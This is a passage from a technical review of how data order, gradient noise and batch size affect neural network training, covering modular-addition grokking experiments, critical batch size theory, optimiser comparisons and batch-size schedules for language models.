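The reshuffled network memorised its training pairs completely. The network trained on pairs sorted by answer did not even learn those.

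LeDoux also tried to measure how much of the gradient was due to order. At chosen epochs, LeDoux reset the network to its state at the start of the epoch and ran three differently shuffled epochs from there. The average gradient of those three epochs gave a direction that did not depend much on order. LeDoux counted the part of the real epoch's gradient outside that direction as the effect of order, and it made up 83% to 89% of the gradient in all four training runs. The share was 87% with reshuffling, which failed, and 84% with the repeated random order, which succeeded, so a large share is not much evidence that an order is useful.

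The network's internal representation of the numbers is better evidence that the order of the data shaped the solution. With the first sorted order, the representation's strongest periodic pattern had a frequency of 101, close to 9,973/99, for all six random seeds.

However, this pattern may not have come from the order of the batches. Each first number has about 30 training pairs, so a sorted batch of 256 contains only about nine different first numbers, mostly spaced 99 apart. The periodic structure is therefore already present within each batch. The repeated random order has a similar problem, because it also repeats the same batches, while reshuffling forms new ones. LeDoux acknowledges this and treats the grouping and the sequence as one thing. Neither LeDoux's experiments nor Min's comparison includes a run that keeps the same batches and shuffles only their order.

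The reshuffled result also rests on a single seed. The repeated random order succeeded with all six seeds and the sorted order with five of six, so those successes are not accidents, but it is less certain that reshuffling always fails. When LeDoux used the modulus 97 and trained on 26.5% of the pairs, every order except sorting by answer led to generalisation. Averaged over five seeds, the gap was much smaller:

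| Weight decay | Sorted by remainder | Repeated random order | Reshuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 230 epochs | 230 epochs | 253 epochs |
| 0.05 | 390 epochs | 381 epochs | 437 epochs |
| 0.01 | 1,375 epochs | 1,206 epochs | 1,776 epochs |

Fixed orders do not always help. In Min's language models, fixing everything gave the worst result. LeDoux suggests that modular addition is unusual because its rule is periodic, so even a random sequence of numbers contains some periodic structure that the network can use. Ordinary text does not necessarily contain such structure.

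### Can order free a network that has memorised?

None of these experiments shows that order alone moves a network out of a memorising solution. The modular addition networks all started from random parameters, so those experiments test which solution an order leads to. LeDoux trained a network that memorised its data under reshuffling, but did not then switch it to one of the fixed orders. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas did start from memorised random labels, but they varied regularisation and momentum, not the order of the data.

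LeDoux proposes that reshuffling could play a part in ordinary grokking. The signal shared by all orders would slowly lower the edge of the memorising basin until a random displacement caused by the data order pushed the network over it. The experiments did not test this conjecture, and it cannot explain all grokking, because networks can also grok under full-batch descent, where the data have no order.

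The second-order formula is a reason to doubt that data order has much effect by itself. Both of its terms vanish at a perfect fit, so training on the same examples in any order leaves the parameters unchanged unless something else, such as label noise or weight decay, keeps producing errors. In that case, reshuffling would add a drift towards solutions where the examples' gradients agree more, but none of these studies measured whether that drift improves a memorising network's predictions on new data. A direct test would train copies of one such network from the same starting parameters on identical batches, changing only the order of the batches.

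## What does gradient noise cost in training speed?

Gradient noise makes each update less effective, so a network trained with small batches needs more updates to reach a given loss. Whether this makes training slower depends on how much hardware is available. The number of examples processed largely determines how much computation training uses. The number of updates limits how fast training can go, even with unlimited hardware, because each update starts from the result of the previous one. Elapsed time depends on both numbers and on how many processors share each batch.

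### How much one update achieves

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, calculated how far a single noisy SGD step can lower the loss. Let g be the full gradient, H the Hessian and K the covariance of the single-example gradients. The expected loss after a step is about

L − η‖g‖² + (η²/2)(gᵀHg + tr(HK)/B).

The term with K is the cost of the noise. With the best learning rate for each batch size, the loss falls by

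ΔL_max / (1 + C/B), where C = tr(HK)/(gᵀHg)

and ΔL_max is the most that a noiseless step could achieve. C is the gradient noise scale. If the loss curves equally in every direction, H cancels and C becomes tr(K)/‖g‖², the simple noise scale from the theory of Adam.

For the four examples with gradients −3, −1, 1 and 7, the variance is 14 and the mean is 1, so C = 14. With independent draws, a batch of 1 achieves a fifteenth as much as a noiseless step, a batch of 14 achieves half as much, and a batch of 140 achieves 91% as much.

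### The critical batch size

Suppose C stays constant and noiseless training would need S updates to reach some target loss. Training with batch size B then needs

updates = S(1 + C/B)

examples = E(1 + B/C), where E = SC.

The second line is the first multiplied by B. Training cannot reach the target in fewer than S updates or with fewer than E examples, whatever the batch size. At B = C, it takes 2S updates and 2E examples. McCandlish and colleagues call C the critical batch size.

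For example, let S = 10,000 and C = 1,000. Suppose a processor takes 0.1 seconds to handle 100 examples, each batch has one processor per 100 examples, and processors communicate instantly.

| Batch size | Updates | Examples | Processors | Elapsed time | Processor-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 110,000 | 11 million | 1 | 3.1 hours | 3.1 |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 20 million | 10 | 33 minutes | 5.6 |
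| 10,000 | 11,000 | 110 million | 100 | 18 minutes | 31 |

Raising the batch size from 100 to 1,000 makes training 5.5 times as fast but takes 1.8 times as much computation. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 makes training only 1.8 times as fast and takes 5.5 times as much computation. On a single processor, the batch of 10,000 has no advantage, because training would take 31 hours instead of the three needed with a batch of 100.

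To measure C, McCandlish and colleagues trained networks at many batch sizes, tuned the learning rate for each, and fitted the trade-off between updates and examples. The table gives some of their results, in images or tokens.

| Task | C early in training | C, average | Simple noise scale, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 20 | 200 | 900 |
| CIFAR-10 images | 300 | 900 | 2,000 |
| ImageNet images | 1,000 | 15,000 | 30,000 |
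| Predicting text | 700 | 100,000 | 150,000 |
| Reconstructing house-number images | 10 | 40 | 2 |

The noise scale is a useful but rough guide, since it was 4.5 times too high for MNIST and 20 times too low for the last task. C rises during training because the gradient shrinks while the differences between examples remain, so the formulas simplify by treating it as constant.

The noise scale also depends on the learning rate. It rose 16-fold when the researchers cut η/B by a factor of 16 partway through a run, and returned to roughly its old value when they restored the original settings. A measurement of the noise scale is therefore informative only if the learning rate is well tuned.

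The theory covers how fast the training loss falls but not generalisation. McCandlish and colleagues note that the critical batch size would be lower if gradient noise were beneficial.

### How large a batch can language models use?

The simple noise scale assumes plain SGD and equal curvature in every direction, and neither assumption holds for language models trained with Adam. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) therefore measured the limit directly in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*. They took copies of two OLMo language models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, saved at different points in training, and trained each copy for another 2 billion tokens at each of several batch sizes. They then looked for the largest batch size whose final loss was no more than 0.01 above that of any smaller one.

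This limit was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly and levelled off at around 4,096 documents, or 17 million tokens, for both models. The simple noise scale was several orders of magnitude lower, and for the larger model it did not follow the same trend.

The two studies define the critical batch size differently, which may explain part of the gap. At McCandlish and colleagues' critical batch size, C, a run already needs twice the minimum number of examples, while Merrill and colleagues look for the point where the loss starts to get worse. Their tolerance of 0.01 is also loose late in training, when the loss falls very slowly. At the largest batch size they tried, 8,192 documents, 2 billion tokens are enough for only about 60 updates, so their test might miss a real drop in efficiency.

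### How small a batch can they use?

In *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 30 million parameters on 600 million tokens, using batch sizes from 1 to 4,096 sequences. That allows about 1.2 million updates at the smallest batch size and 286 at the largest. They tuned each of four optimisers separately at every batch size, and all four did best with the smallest batches. SGD without momentum was competitive at small batch sizes but fell behind as the batches grew.

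Small batches also did well in larger models. With 1.3 billion parameters, SGD at B = 1 matched AdamW at B = 512, and Adam at B = 1 did better, although the researchers had not tuned the AdamW baseline. In a model with 124 million parameters, where they tuned the learning rates, Adam at B = 1 only matched AdamW at B = 512. The formula predicts a tie when both batch sizes are well below C, because the number of examples needed is then close to its minimum.

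Earlier studies found that very small batches did badly. Marek and colleagues attribute this to Adam's β₂, which sets how quickly old gradients lose weight in the optimiser's running average of squared gradients. With β₂ = 0.95, a gradient's weight halves in about 13.5 updates. That is about 6,900 sequences at a batch size of 512 but fewer than 14 at a batch size of 1, too few for a reliable average. They fix this by keeping the half-life constant in tokens, which means raising β₂ to the power of the new batch size divided by the old one. Going from 512 to 1 gives 0.95^(1/512) ≈ 0.9999.

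They then repeated an earlier experiment in which batches of 16 and 32 had done worse than batches of 128 and 256. After they rescaled β₂, the small batches did as well as the large ones. This may also be relevant to Min's repeated-text experiments, because Min did not tune β₂ for each batch size, and B = 16 was already worse than B = 64 after a single pass.

Very small batches still waste hardware, because a processor spends more time moving data than computing. Marek and colleagues recommend the smallest batch that keeps the hardware working at full speed. They estimate this batch size could be as little as a few thousand tokens on one processor but many millions on a large cluster.

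### How should the learning rate change with batch size?

For SGD, the calculation by McCandlish and colleagues also gives the best learning rate:

η = η_max / (1 + C/B).

If C is 1,000, raising B from 10 to 20 nearly doubles the best learning rate. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 raises the best rate by a third, and going from 10,000 to 20,000 raises it by only 5%. The best rate is therefore proportional to B for small batches, which keeps η/B constant, as diffusion theory requires. Large batches have little noise left to remove, so the curvature of the loss limits the step. McCandlish and colleagues found this pattern when they trained an image classifier with SGD.

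Adam needs a different rule because it divides each step by the typical size of recent gradients, which includes the noise. In the earlier plateau example (mean gradient 0.01, variance 1), the average step was about 6% of η at B = 32 and 22% at B = 512. The larger batch makes the average step about four times as large, but the same amount of data provides only a sixteenth as many steps. To cover the same distance, η has to rise about fourfold, the square root of the increase in batch size.

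For a parameter whose mean gradient is 1, noise hardly matters, so the average step is close to η at both batch sizes. The learning rate would have to rise about 16-fold to make up for the smaller number of steps at the larger batch size. A network contains both kinds of parameter, so no single change in learning rate suits all of them.

This may help explain why measurements with Adam disagree. McCandlish and colleagues found that the best learning rate rose in proportion to B raised to a power between 0.5 and 1, depending on the task, before levelling off. Marek and colleagues found that it rose only about 3-fold from B = 1 to B = 1,024, whereas the square-root rule predicts a 32-fold rise.

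In *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026) looked for a reliable rule for adjusting Muon's settings to the batch size, B. Muon is a newer optimiser that makes the update to each weight matrix about equally strong in all directions. One theoretical argument gives a learning rate proportional to B, and another gives one proportional to the square root of B. The researchers tried 216 combinations of rules for the learning rate, weight decay and momentum on a language model, and 648 on an image network. The best overall rule for images scaled the learning rate with the square root of B, while the best for language kept it fixed and raised weight decay on the matrices in proportion to B. The best learning-rate rule also varied within the language experiments, where the square root worked best up to 512,000 tokens per batch and a fixed rate worked best above that.

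To see where a single rule fails, they raised the batch size of a language model 16-fold partway through training and the learning rate fourfold. After the same number of further tokens, the loss was higher than in a run that kept the small batch. They then repeated the switch but kept small-batch updates in the 768 directions, out of about 85 million, where the loss curved most sharply. This removed 35% to 59.5% of the gap in loss for switches made before the last part of training. Keeping small-batch updates in 768 random directions instead changed the gap by at most 3%.

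### The best optimiser changes too

Dang and colleagues also compared five optimisers on a language model trained on 1.7 billion tokens, tuning each at every batch size. SOAP, which adapts its steps using statistics of whole weight matrices, was best from 128,000 to 1 million tokens per batch. At 2 million tokens it fell to third, with a loss 0.021 higher than the related method Shampoo.

They explain how such reversals can happen by comparing SGD with Newton's method, which divides the gradient in each direction by the curvature. In a direction with curvature 0.01, Newton's method multiplies the step by 100. This quickly corrects errors in that flat direction but also multiplies the noise by 100. They prove that for some quadratic losses, SGD is better at B = 1 and Newton's method is better when the batch contains all the data, even with the best settings for each. How much gradient noise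 slows training therefore depends on how much the optimiser amplifies it, and a critical batch size measured with one optimiser may not apply to another.

### Does noise change the path of single-pass training?

Vyas and colleagues compared batch sizes after equal numbers of updates. They trained image networks on ImageNet and CIFAR-5m (a synthetic set of 5 million images resembling CIFAR-10), and a 124-million-parameter language model on web text. When no training examples were repeated, noisier runs had a higher loss throughout training.

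This is consistent with the success Marek and colleagues had with tiny batches, because they compared runs that had processed the same number of tokens. In the table for C = 1,000, the largest batch needs the fewest updates, but the smallest needs the fewest examples.

A higher loss could mean that noise had led the network to a worse region or had only slowed it down. To find out which, Vyas and colleagues trained the language model with a batch size of 64 for 2,880 updates, then switched to 512 for the remaining 1,920. The loss dropped sharply after the switch, then followed the curve of a run that had used 512 from the start, but some updates behind. On CIFAR-5m, the loss joined the low-noise curve with no lag. When they added noise partway through instead, the loss jumped and then followed the high-noise curve.

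Two networks can have the same loss and still make different predictions, so the researchers also compared the predicted probabilities. They defined the distance between two networks as half the sum of the absolute differences in those probabilities. If one network gives two classes probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and another gives 0.5 to each, the distance is 0.2. After the switch to larger batches, the network's distance from a low-noise network with the same loss was about the same as the distance between two low-noise networks with different random starting parameters. Without the switch, it was farther from the low-noise network.

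Based on these results, Vyas and colleagues proposed the "golden path" hypothesis that, in single-pass training, SGD roughly follows the path of noiseless gradient descent, with random deviations that disappear soon after the noise is reduced. They prove a version for quadratic losses with added Gaussian noise. The gradient of a quadratic loss is linear in the parameters, so the mean position of many noisy runs is exactly the noiseless one, and the deviations only add to the expected loss. But a quadratic loss has only one valley, so the theorem doesn't rule out noise moving a real network into a different valley.

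They found the opposite when they trained the same kinds of network with repeated passes over small subsets, such as 50,000 of the CIFAR-5m images or about 100 million tokens of text. Low-noise runs were ahead at first but levelled off at a higher test loss than the noisy runs reached.

Later work, using different tests, mostly supports the hypothesis. Corlouer and colleagues found that in deep linear networks, SGD on fresh data ends at the same solution as gradient flow if the labels have no noise. Merrill and colleagues found only small differences in final loss between language models trained with small, large and growing batches.

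However, Marek and colleagues argue that poor settings explain many reports of Adam doing badly with small batches, including Vyas and colleagues' study. That study used the same learning rate for batches of 64 and 512, so tuning might have narrowed the gap between the curves. Its ImageNet runs also made ten passes over randomly altered images, which only approximates fresh data. The main finding, that noise gives no lasting advantage on fresh data, seems sound, but the evidence that networks learn the same function comes from two fairly small models.

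### When a deadline favours fewer processors

When data are repeated, the small batches that generalise best also need the most updates, so better generalisation conflicts with faster training. Min studied this using deadlines set as a number of updates. A larger batch uses more GPUs (the processors that train these models) and covers more data in the same number of updates.

For the 1.5B model trained on a billion tokens, a large batch on 64 GPUs gave the best result when training was limited to 8,000 updates. With 32,000 updates, a small batch on 16 GPUs did better.

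This happens because a run with B = 64 covers the data only about twice in 8,000 updates, while a run with B = 512 covers it about 17 times. With 32,000 updates, the small-batch run completes more than eight epochs. The large-batch run cannot use all of the extra time, because its validation loss was lowest after about 3,800 updates (8 epochs) with the original recipe and 13,400 (28 epochs) with the improved one, and more training makes it worse. The usual practice of spreading training over as many GPUs as possible can therefore lead to a worse model even when time is short.

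At much larger scales, training with the best batch size may take too long to be practical. Min extrapolated the results to a model with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of unique text. Getting within 0.001 of the lowest loss would take about 214 epochs, or 340 million updates, with batches of 1,536 sequences. At 2.1 seconds per update on 6,144 H100 GPUs, training would last 22.6 years.

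Min calls these figures illustrative. They extend the fitted trends to a model 47 times as large as any in the experiments and to over 3,000 times as much unique text. They also describe training almost to the optimum. A developer could accept a higher loss and stop much earlier or use larger batches.

More GPUs can also speed up each update without changing the batch size, by splitting the model into smaller parts. In Min's simulation, splitting the 70B model among eight times as many GPUs made updates 3.75 times as fast, and splitting it further did not help. Training would still take about six years on roughly 49,000 GPUs.

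### Using noise early and removing it later

Noise seems most useful early in training, so a natural compromise is to reduce it later. Near a minimum, noise keeps the parameters moving around it. In the simplest diffusion theory, this adds about ησ²/(4B) to the loss for each direction, where σ² is the variance of a single example's gradient. With η = 0.1, B = 100, σ² = 1 and 100 directions, the added loss is 0.025.

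Dividing the learning rate by ten or multiplying the batch size by ten would reduce the added loss to 0.0025. Both options use the same number of examples to cover a given distance, but the lower learning rate needs ten times as many updates, so the larger batch is faster if enough processors are available. The two are equivalent only while the theory holds, and Dang and colleagues found in their experiment that sharp directions can make a sudden increase in batch size harm training.

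Vyas and colleagues used about half as much data by raising the batch size from 64 to 512 mid-run. That run processed about 1.2 million sequences, compared with 2.5 million for a run with the same number of updates at 512, and ended only slightly behind on the same loss curve.

Developers of large language models already enlarge batches during training. *Adaptive Batch Size Schedules for Distributed Training of Language Models* (Lau, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives several examples, including GPT-3, whose batches grew from 32,000 to 3.2 million tokens early in training. Another is Llama 3 405B, whose batches started at 4 million tokens and grew to 8 million after training on 252 million tokens and to 16 million after 2.87 trillion.

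Merrill and colleagues tested such a schedule on a model with 1 billion parameters. They doubled the batch size from 1,024 to 2,048 documents after 168 billion tokens, and again to 4,096 after 503 billion. They also raised the learning rate by a factor of √2 at each doubling, so η/B fell by only 29% each time. The schedule mainly reduced the number of updates. The table gives training loss after 608 billion tokens and after another 50 billion, during which the learning rate fell to zero.

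| Batch size | Updates saved | Loss before final stage | Loss after final stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 throughout | – | 2.6057 | 2.5486 |
| 1,024, rising to 4,096 | 43% | 2.5891 | 2.5433 |
| 4,096 throughout | 75% | 2.5962 | 2.5506 |

The growing batch had the lowest loss, but the constant large batch's loss was only 0.007 higher, and it needed far fewer updates. The constant small batch did best on a set of standard question-answering tasks. Growing the batch clearly saved time, but its advantage over a constant large batch is small.

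Batch size can also be adjusted during training according to the measured gradient noise. Lau and colleagues enlarge the next batch whenever the estimated variance of the batch gradient exceeds a chosen fraction of the gradient's squared length. If the single-example variance is 1,000, the squared length is 1 and the chosen fraction is a quarter, the batch needs 4,000 examples. If the gradient then shrinks to half its length, the batch needs 16,000. In language models with up to 3 billion parameters, this method did better than constant batch sizes and fixed schedules.

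Such a rule chooses the batch size for efficient optimisation, which may be the wrong criterion when data repeat. In experiments by Keskar and colleagues, switching to large batches after only a few epochs lost the benefit of small ones. A schedule meant to limit memorisation may therefore have to keep the noise for longer than the critical batch size suggests, which requires more updates.
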